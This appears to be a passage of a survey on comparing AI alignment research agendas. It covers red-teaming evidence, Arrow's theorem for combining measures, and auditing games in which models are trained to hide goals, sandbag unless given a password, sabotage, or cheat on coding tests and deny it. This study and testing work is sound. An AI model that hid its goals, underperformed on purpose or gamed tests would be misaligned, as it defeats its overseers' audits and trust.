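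*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which the non-profit research organisation Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce is taking no payment and will have access to models' unedited reasoning. However, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A favourable report would be more convincing than OpenAI's own assurance, but readers would also need to know which requests for access OpenAI had refused, which Transluce plans to publish.

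### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

Red-teaming provides its strongest evidence when it finds a failure. A single reproducible harmful response proves that the model is capable of producing it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and it needs no success rate. No number of passes can prove that a model is incapable of producing a harmful response, because the next attack might work.

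Proving that a weakness exists is different from showing that it is common. Kaur calculates how much a result should change someone's belief about which of two failure rates is correct, when one is half the other. The table expresses some of the results for a 520-prompt test as changes in the odds.

| Rates under comparison | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
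| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 times, favouring 0.5% | 6.8 times, favouring 0.5% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times, favouring 0.05% | 1.5 times, favouring 0.1% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times, favouring 0.005% | 1.95 times, favouring 0.01% |

In the top row, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. A clean result is stronger evidence still. In the bottom row, where failures are rare, a clean result is almost no evidence for the lower rate because both models would probably pass, while one failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. A developer can therefore learn quite a lot from passes about common, moderate harms, but very little about rare, catastrophic ones, which are the main concern in alignment research.

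Better testers can get much more evidence from each attempt. In another of Kaur's examples, a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about the rates in the middle row. But if the team would also break 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence about whether the model is safe.

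Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real red teams rarely know theirs. The hypothetical team's 1,000 attacks would be much more reassuring if the team had recently broken several models known to be unsafe, but not similar models that were sound. For instance, it might have found flaws that other researchers had planted in the unsafe models. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the model withstood the attacks because it was robust or because the attacks were weak.

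## Why the scores cannot be combined into one ranking

Suppose the four invented teams have dealt with the problems in their own measures. For example, the red team has a good record against models with planted flaws, and the oversight team has tested real experts. A funder who wants to rank the agendas might make a table with agendas as rows and measures as columns, then look for a way to total each row.

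### Empty cells

| Agenda | Faithfulness score | Share of gap recovered | Theorem proved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| Scalable oversight | – | 0.5 | – | – |
| Agent foundations | – | – | Yes | – |
| Red-teaming | – | – | – | 0% |

Twelve of the sixteen cells are empty. Researchers could fill a few of them. For example, a red team could try to fool the oversight team's judges, and theorists have already proved some results about debate. But more research could not produce an attack success rate for a theorem, because that measure doesn't apply to theorems.

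Filling in a cell doesn't always help either. If attackers fool the judges 20% of the time, the last column will contain 20% for people using an oversight method and 0% for a language model. The two rates have the same name but measure different things, so they fail the condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.

Even if every cell held a sound number, the funder would still have to turn each row into a single total.

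### Scales and arithmetic

The arithmetic that makes sense depends on what the numbers mean.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Meaningful comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Which is greater | Places in a race | Rankings |
| Differences | How far apart things are | Temperature in Celsius | Differences and averages |
| Ratios | How many times greater one is | Length | Ratios and percentages as well |

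A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C. The ratio depends on where someone put the zero, and in Fahrenheit the same days are 68° and 50°.

Averaging has a similar problem when scores show only order. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audits alignment benchmarks, scoring each one on eight dimensions as 0, 1 or 2 for a feature that is absent, partial or substantive. Suppose one benchmark scores 2 and 0 on two dimensions and another scores 1 and 1. Their averages are equal. If a substantive feature scored 3 instead of 2, the order of the grades would be the same, but the first benchmark would have the higher average.

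Some alignment measures are on a better scale than this, because the ratios between methods' scores stay the same even if the ceiling is wrong. Lowering the ceiling from 90% to 80% raised the oversight team's score from 0.5 to 0.75, but it multiplies every method's score on those questions by 1.5, so a method that recovers twice as much of the gap as another will still do so.

A score can be on a ratio scale for what it measures directly but at most an ordinal scale for safety. For example, if the attack success rate falls from 2% to 1%, half as many attacks succeed, but nobody knows whether the danger also halves.

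### Shares of the best result

A common way to put different measures on one scale is to divide each score by the best score anyone has achieved on that measure, then add up the results. This looks neutral, but it isn't. Suppose agendas A and B have the following scores on measures X and Y, where higher is better:

| Agenda | X | Y | Total with A and B only | Total after C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
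| A | 8 | 4 | 8/8 + 4/6 = 1.67 | 8/16 + 4/6 = 1.17 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4/8 + 6/6 = 1.50 | 4/16 + 6/6 = 1.25 |
| C | 16 | 0 | – | 16/16 + 0/6 = 1.00 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although neither A nor B has changed. C ranks last, but its high score on X halves the value of each point on X, from 0.75 of a point on Y to 0.375. A beats B whenever a point on X is worth more than half a point on Y, so the funder's choice between A and B depended on a relative weight that nobody chose.

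Dividing each score by a fixed number instead, such as the highest possible score, would stop C from affecting the result. But the fixed numbers also determine how much a gain on one score counts relative to a gain on another, and someone would have to justify that weighting.

Multiplying the scores avoids the need for a shared unit. A gets 8 × 4 = 32 and B gets 4 × 6 = 24, and A stays ahead whatever C scores and whatever units X and Y are in. But multiplying treats equal percentage gains as equally valuable. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 98% to 99%. That is a gain of about 1%, so it would count the same as an oversight method improving from 0.5 to 0.505. The red team could just as correctly report that the model's failure rate halved, and a funder who divided by failure rates would count the same improvement as equal to a rise from 0.5 to 1.

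### Arrow's theorem

The funder could discard the numbers and use only rankings. Three criteria might rank three of the agendas as follows. The details are debatable, but each ranking is defensible.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for today's models | Red-teaming | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
| Relevance to superhuman systems | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations | Red-teaming |
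| Certainty of the results | Agent foundations | Red-teaming | Scalable oversight |

Red-teaming beats scalable oversight on two of the three criteria. Scalable oversight beats agent foundations on two, and agent foundations beats red-teaming on two. Comparing the agendas by majority of criteria therefore produces a cycle, so none of them ranks first.

If the funder compares two agendas and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides the outcome. Agent foundations wins if the funder first compares red-teaming with scalable oversight, but scalable oversight wins if the funder first compares red-teaming with agent foundations.

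The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, no rule for combining several people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
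- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.

Averaging each option's positions, for example, never produces a circle, but it breaks the last condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a benchmark that ranks language models by accuracy, speed and length of output. Among 15 models answering questions on world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 came fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed, and GPT-3.5 overtook it in the overall ranking. The paper reports such reversals in 44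 of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and majority circles in 51.

### From voters to scientific criteria

Arrow was writing about people, but his mathematics doesn't require the voters to be people. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), the philosopher Samir Okasha replaced the voters with Kuhn's criteria for a good scientific theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, and the options with rival theories. He argued that Arrow's conditions are just as reasonable here. For instance, a theory that is better on every criterion should rank higher, and a comparison of two theories shouldn't depend on a third.

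If so, Arrow's theorem would mean that there is no reasonable way to weigh the criteria, whereas Kuhn accepted that there were many. Yet scientists do seem to choose between theories rationally, so Okasha looked for the condition of the theorem that fails in their case.

The philosopher Michael Morreau replied that a rule for choosing theories need not handle every combination of rankings. If Copernicus's theory needs less calculation than Ptolemy's, that could not have been otherwise, so the rule never has to deal with the opposite case. Accuracy is different, because either theory might have fitted the observations better.

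Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted much of this but pointed out that Arrow's result can still hold when many combinations are impossible. He reported a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for the case of two criteria, one fixed in Morreau's sense, and no ties. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but any three theories include at least one pair that a single criterion decides alone.

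Morreau's point partly holds for alignment research. Theorems will probably always be more certain than red-team results, so a funder needn't prepare for the reverse. But faithfulness scores and attack success rates depend on how the research turns out, and just three ordinary-looking rankings produced the circle in the table above.

Okasha preferred a way out that he took from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow let his rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Sen showed that rules with more information can meet Arrow's other conditions. But even if each person's satisfaction were measured on a scale like Celsius, the impossibility would remain unless the rule could also compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

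Even a limited comparison between criteria can be enough to escape the theorem. If every criterion has its own ratio scale with no negative values, percentage changes can be compared across criteria, and that is sufficient. This is why multiplying worked for agendas A and B. Jacob Stegenga, who also replied to Okasha, doubted that scientists often have even this much information, and Okasha largely agreed that in many cases they don't.

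Escaping the theorem also leaves the ranking unsettled. If both scales are fixed, a rule may use the fact that the oversight team's 0.5 is smaller than the interpretability team's 0.8 without breaking any of the conditions. But as Okasha notes, this compares the numbers, not the things they represent. Fixing the scales makes many rules available, so the funder again faces Kuhn's problem of choosing between them.

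Alignment research has no theory that determines how to combine faithfulness with attack success. Bayesian statisticians do have one for their two criteria. They judge a hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand and by how strongly it predicted the evidence, and they multiply the two numbers because the laws of probability require it.

*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests using grades to get around Okasha's result, and Boyer Kassem (2026) continues the discussion in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. A grade contains more information than a place in a ranking, since the best of three agendas on some criterion might still be poor. Grades also allow comparison across criteria if "good" means the same on each. A funder would spend most of the effort deciding what counts as equally good for a theorem and an attack record.

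### Diversity and stability in benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks face a milder version of the funder's problem, since they combine results from many tasks into one ranking of models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks as voters and studies 18 benchmarks. Seven average the models' scores, and the other eleven use only how the models rank on each task.

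For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the tasks disagreed about which models were best. They also looked for changes that shouldn't matter but altered the final ranking as much as possible. For benchmarks that use rankings, they added weaker models. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores closer together without changing their expected order on the task.

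The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the final ranking was. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use rankings. OpenLLM, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, was among the least stable. In the worst case, a model moved 86% of the way from one end of the ranking to the other. On SuperGLUE, where the tasks are more alike, the figure was 33%.

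These results come from a deliberate search for changes that disrupt the rankings, and the random answers could replace nearly all of a task's real ones. Ordinary changes would disrupt them less. But even when every task kept at least half of its real answers, a model on OpenLLM could move 45% of the way through the ranking. The four alignment agendas use measures that have less in common than the tasks in any of these benchmarks, so a combined ranking of the agendas would probably be unstable too.

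Gordienko and colleagues are more hopeful because real rankings often have a structure that helps prevent cycles. If the options can be placed in a single order so that, on each criterion, results get steadily worse on either side of that criterion's best option, majority comparisons across an odd number of criteria never form a cycle. With three options, such an order exists only if at least one option is not ranked last on any criterion. The three agendas above don't meet this condition because each ranks last on one criterion.

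In the researchers' main benchmark, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. This rate depended heavily on the criteria. The rankings were always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% were consistent with one measure each of accuracy, speed and length. Combining criteria works best when they all measure nearly the same thing, which is also when there is least need to combine them.

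### Whether misalignment can be measured at all

The philosopher Travis LaCroix makes a stronger claim. The funder's problem so far has been to combine several measures, but LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring even one system's degree of misalignment is "impossible in principle". The argument runs as follows:

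1. To measure how far a system's objective is from the true objective, someone must first state the true objective precisely.
2. For complex social or ethical tasks, nobody can. That is why developers gave the system a proxy to begin with.
3. A reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the true objective would allow developers to design a better proxy.
4. They can't do this, so they don't have such a measure, and any benchmark that claims to provide one is circular.

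LaCroix allows that simple, well-specified tasks may be exceptions. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls alignment a matter of degree. These claims are consistent, since something can have degrees that nobody can measure.

The argument is right that no benchmark can certify its own target, but people can often tell that a proxy is wrong without being able to state the true objective. LaCroix does this himself with predictive policing, where software trained on arrest records is supposed to predict crime. Without needing a formula for a just society, he points out that arrests reflect where the police have been as well as where crimes happen.

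Step 3 is also doubtful, because a measure can be reliable without being useful for training. The clinicians' grades in a full sandwiching experiment may measure the remaining error well but be far too slow and expensive to serve as the model's objective. Other measures are reliable only until someone optimises for them, as when AI agents found ways to raise their measured share of the gap recovered without solving the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a general pattern of this kind, in which selection or optimisation exposes a mismatch between a proxy and an independently measured target.

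*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the true objective. Researchers would train a system on some proxies and assess it on others they had held back. If a chatbot's user ratings rose while expert reviews of its answers got worse, for example, its developers would have good reason to think that training on the ratings was making the chatbot worse, but they wouldn't know how much worse. The test would miss any flaw that all the proxies shared, such as a mistake that both users and experts tend to make.

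A more practical worry is that slight misalignment may still cause serious harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines a proxy's error mathematically and proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist at any level of error, however small. The proof constructs one that agrees with human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. According to the paper, this example is unnatural, and most natural proxies will probably be fine if the conditions on them are strong enough.

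*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived example. In a simple model, a system that receives even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate state may stay there and never reach the goal. A score of 99% on a test of alignment could hide serious harm in the other 1%, just as a high faithfulness score can, though neither result makes measurement impossible.

### Comparisons that remain possible

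None of these arguments rules out every comparison. Anyone who accepts the measures can rank one agenda above another when it is better on every measure, and leave the other pairs unranked. This partial ranking has no cycles and doesn't depend on an exchange rate between measures. However, a single contrary measure is enough to leave a pair unranked, so adding measures tends to leave more pairs unranked. The method can't rank A, B and C, because each beats each of the others on at least one measure.

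When majority comparisons don't produce a full ranking or a single winner, they can sometimes still produce a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues recommend keeping the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. In one collection of 80 datasets, this eliminated some options in 18 of the 19 cases where nothing else had worked. A funder would have to keep all three agendas in the circle, but could drop a fourth that lost to each of them.

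A stated purpose helps more, because it shows which measures matter and roughly how much. LaCroix similarly would replace the question of whether a system is aligned with whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. People can answer those questions, at least roughly, for a particular system and use without a universal scale of misalignment.

A rough answer is often enough to make a decision. To choose between A and B, the funder only needs to know whether a point on X is worth more than half a point on Y. People who disagree about the exact exchange rate between X and Y may still agree about that.

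Combining the scores into one ranking requires knowing what each score implies for outcomes, and the scores don't contain that information. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a failure by a more capable model can do more harm, so it may be better to track expected harm than the failure rate alone. If the failure rate halves every year while the harm from each failure triples, expected harm grows by 50% a year even though the safety score improves. A common measure for the four agendas would need similar information about every column of the table. The proposed measures (shared test problems, theory-of-impact statements, contributions to a safety case and estimates of risk reduction) are different attempts to supply it.

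## Testing different methods on the same planted flaw

The most direct of these proposals is to give different methods the same task and count how often each succeeds. An interpretability tool and a red-teamer's prompts can both help someone look for a hidden flaw in a model, so researchers can compare them without converting a faithfulness score into an attack success rate. Whoever marks the answers has to know what the flaw is, so researchers usually plant it themselves.

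### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, the organisers plant a flaw in a model and investigators try to work out what it is. A typical game goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a flaw, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and train a model to have it. This makes it a model organism.
2. They train the model not to admit the flaw when someone asks.
3. They check that it still shows the flaw more often than the original model does.
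4. Investigators who don't know the flaw receive the model and some tools. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or alter its internal activity.
5. The investigators submit their conclusions, and a judge who knows the answer marks them.
6. New investigators repeat the exercise with different tools. The change in the success rate measures how much a tool helps.

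Some games include models with no planted flaw, to see how often investigators raise false alarms.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks. Its model had a secret goal of writing whatever a reward model would rate highly. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it may favour features that don't make an answer better.) *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its secret found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, among other techniques (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

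Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. It describes three agents with different jobs:

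- The first investigated the model with the secret goal, using chat, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. It found the goal in 13% of runs and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42%.
- The second wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
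- The third held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

These percentages aren't a ranking of the agents, because each had a different task. The first agent's results may also be unrepresentative, because the team used the same model to develop the agent and to test it.

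Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to finding the secret goal. Outside auditors may not have the training data, but they might eventually be able to find such goals without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. Agents that used it on the same model did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

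### Marks's proposal for auditing research

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued that being able to measure which tools help was a more important advance than the auditing agents themselves. People who design network architectures can all aim for lower prediction error after efficient training, whereas alignment researchers argue about which approaches are working and defer to a few prominent people. Marks proposed that the job of an auditing researcher is "to build tools which increase auditing agent performance" on a standard set of tests.

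Marks's main example is model diffing, the search for differences between two models, such as the same model before and after some training. Researchers in this area might say that they test a technique by applying it to some models and seeing whether the results look right. Marks would have them give the technique to an auditing agent and measure whether the agent succeeds more often at a task, such as discovering that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned in other ways too.

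Researchers could use the same test to decide between methods that disturb a model's internal activity to bring out something it normally suppresses. Several groups had developed such methods, but each had designed its own evaluation, so nobody could tell which worked best.

Marks cautioned that the field had only one good test model for open-ended audits, the one with the secret goal. That model was odd because it had learned from documents that more or less stated its goal, so an investigator who found one of them would have most of the answer. New test models would take a lot of work, and researchers would have to keep updating them as AI changed. Most of the work in an audit goes into thinking of the right hypothesis, and a researcher who already knows it may accidentally steer the agent towards it. For these reasons, Marks claimed only that an agent's success rate has "the right shape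 to be a progress metric".

### Results from AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, supplied many of the missing test models in 2026. Their AuditBench contains 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it. They combined each approach with two methods of training models not to confess, producing four models per behaviour.

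The investigator is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and it gets at most one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups. The table shows six of these set-ups.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with varied prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
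| User sampling with varied prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | The agent writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

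In the top three set-ups, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the benefit came from combining them with the second model.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write messages as if it were the user, some of those messages said the user worked at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's stated employer and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

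White-box tools were useful mainly on the easiest targets. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

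An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests provided. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool's poor score may therefore reflect the agent's limitations, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

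*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool with a slightly higher score. Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on also works on copies with behaviours that weren't in its training. The paper reports that agents using it succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, since the current version of the AuditBench paper reports 58% for text completion.

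The same add-on, which was the best tool on the other test, did less well on a replica of the model with the secret goal. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without the add-on, but it never revealed the most important fact, which was the goal the habits served.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Marks's post, said his largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from the kinds of misalignment he finds most worrying. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so talking to them is a powerful way to uncover what they're hiding. He doesn't expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. If he's right, AuditBench's results favoring prompting over interpretability could be misleading. Greenblatt offered this as a caveat, and Marks had raised a similar worry in the post.

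Later experiments show that the way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but some were still much easier to investigate than others. They also had new models learn the quirks from the first group's answers. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the new ones. A more realistic method, which built the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, also tended to make it hard to find.

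Planted flaws can make white-box tools look either better or worse than they are, so marking every tool down would not correct for the artificial training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a flaw can damage a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 published models in a way that did less damage. The logit lens, a white-box tool that reads a model's provisional guesses at the next word from its middle layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

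As a remedy, Marks suggests testing auditors on flaws that developers didn't intend but have since discovered. For instance, an agent could try to find the excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. This gives only a partial answer key, because the model may have other flaws that are still unknown.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try something similar in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while changing only a small share of the numbers that training would normally adjust. A model that already has the tendency should pick the behaviour up more easily. An earlier search had found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. When the researchers adjusted only 5% of those numbers, the model learned this behaviour to 64% of the level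 that full training produced. It didn't learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours the earlier search hadn't found in it. Someone has to guess the behaviour before the method can be used, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

Kane and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen-based versions of the AuditBench models. They first used criteria set in advance to select the seven models that showed their planted behaviour clearly enough. If a model barely shows its planted flaw, a tool that finds nothing may not be at fault.

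### Averages that hide large differences

Fabien Roger, another commenter on Marks's post, expected auditing methods to score close to 0% or 100% on any given test model, with scores varying widely between models. If so, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters little. It would be more useful to build realistic models on which every existing method fails, and then find a method that clearly succeeds. Roger suspected the field might end up with a collection of tricks, each suited to one kind of flaw.

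Other games have produced results near both extremes. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's methods on three models that would sabotage the company but had not been trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and raised no false alarm about two benign models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), two of five models deliberately underperformed unless they received a password. Shenoy and colleagues say that none of the ten detection methods in that study could reliably identify them. Shenoy and colleagues' own add-on gave a weak signal, reporting this kind of underperformance in 33% of responses from the two models and in about 16% from other misaligned models without the flaw.

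AuditBench's averages conceal similar differences. Some of its models express scepticism about particular AI laws. On one of these, ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, and prefilling with varied prompts in 15. Petri has a lower average than ordinary chat, but it was much better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong:

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With Petri transcripts |
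|---|---|---|
| Defers to users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Both | 77 of 128 runs | 78 of 128 runs |

On these two behaviours alone, the set-ups score almost the same. Ordinary chat scores higher across all 14 because of which other behaviours the researchers included, and nobody knows how often each kind of flaw will occur in future systems. The weighting problem therefore remains, even though every tool now has a score in the same unit.

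Marks replied that he probably takes intermediate scores more seriously than Roger does, though he wasn't sure the disagreement was important. He agreed that building the test models is the hard part. The model with a secret goal took an estimated 8 to 12 months of full-time work, about 30% of which probably went into developing and checking a new training technique. He thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. Sheshadri and colleagues have since produced 56 models with largely automated methods, but most have a single isolated behaviour, whereas the earlier model had dozens of habits that all served one goal.

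### Ngo's objection to progress metrics

Better test models might solve all of these problems. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that trying to make a number go up is the wrong approach to alignment altogether.

Ngo draws on Kuhn to argue that nobody can score a revolutionary theory against the one it replaces. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo thinks physicists after Galileo would have missed most of the progress that followed if they had settled on a metric to improve, because they couldn't have known which metrics mattered.

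He concludes that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and he thinks it is appropriate for them to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field.

Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but denied that his was bad. He said that Ngo's argument, if it were sound, would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, even if nobody scored the results. In his view, someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that nobody else can. Atomic physicists proved the worth of their ideas in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

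The example supports only part of Marks's case. It shows that a test can confirm an insight once someone has had it, and Marks is happy for researchers to devise such tests afterwards. But a scientist in 1890 trying to maximise explosive power per gram would have studied chemistry, and would have made better explosives for years without discovering the atomic nucleus. Researchers could likewise keep improving at a fixed set of auditing games without learning to detect the most dangerous tendencies of advanced AI, if those turn out to be of a kind that nobody now knows how to plant.

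Another reader of the post had a related worry that a capable system might exploit the auditors' blind spots. This reader would hesitate to trust a new model that passed an audit, even if the audit had found the planted flaw every time.

Some evidence also supports Marks. The introspection add-on was a new kind of tool, and testing on AuditBench showed its value even though the benchmark came first. But the add-on was still used to find the kind of flaw that AuditBench contains. Auditing games therefore seem useful for choosing tools for next month's audit, but their results seem a poor reason to stop funding research that might change what auditors look for. Researchers should also expect people, or AI agents, to find ways of raising the score without getting better at auditing, as agents did when they were scored on the share of the gap recovered.

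### Methods that the games leave out

Auditing games compare tools that an auditor can use, including interpretability and much of red-teaming. This lets a funder compare results from two of the four agendas on the same measure. Scalable oversight fits less well. Debate, for example, might help check an investigator's report but not find the flaw.

A planted-flaw test can't assess a theorem about idealised agents unless someone turns it into a tool. It also excludes most training methods, because a method that stops flaws from developing gets no credit when the organisers plant one on purpose. Researchers judge such methods in other ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where AI agents worked on ten known faults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored such methods on public safety benchmarks.

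In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (22 November 2026), the pseudonymous writer frmsaul called for a large benchmark of safety research tasks with numerical, easily checked results. It would include auditing games, puzzles about the inside of a network, and tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The aim is to find out which AI models are good at which kinds of safety research, so that researchers know what they can delegate. The benchmark might also expose models that deliberately do such work badly, and frmsaul hopes that AI companies would compete for the top score.

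The benchmark would rank AI models, not research agendas. To produce a single overall score, someone would have to decide how much an auditing game should count relative to a jailbreak test. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide "which metrics are worth maximizing and why". Some questions would be hard to include, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

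## Theory-of-impact statements

Auditing games don't show what will happen after a result, such as whether anyone will use a technique or whether it will work on more capable models. A theory of impact, sometimes called a theory of change, is meant to address this by listing the steps expected to lead from a research result to a reduction in harm. If every project wrote one, a funder could compare those steps even though the projects' scores can't be compared.

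### Two chains

The table gives possible chains for two of the invented results. Bold type marks the step on which each chain depends most.

| Step | Explanation scoring 0.8 | Theorem about an idealised agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team explains how a model does one harmless task | The theorist proves that an agent meeting certain axioms never resists being switched off |
| 2 | Researchers extend the method to larger models and to behaviour such as deception | Other theorists extend the proof to agents with limited computing power |
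| 3 | **Auditors use the method to find a hidden goal that other tests miss** | **Engineers find a way to train a real system that meets the axioms** |
| 4 | The developer holds the model back and fixes it | Developers adopt the training method, even if it costs more |
| 5 | No competitor releases a similar model without checking it | No competitor releases a similar model trained without it |

A faithfulness score doesn't show whether interpretability research made a difference, because ordinary prompting might have found the model's hidden goal anyway. A safety theorem has no practical benefit if nobody can build a system that meets its axioms, and the proof doesn't establish whether anyone can.

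Writing the chains side by side also simplifies the comparison. The last step is nearly the same in both, so a funder who only wants to choose between the projects can mostly ignore it and focus on steps 2 to 4.

### Nanda's list

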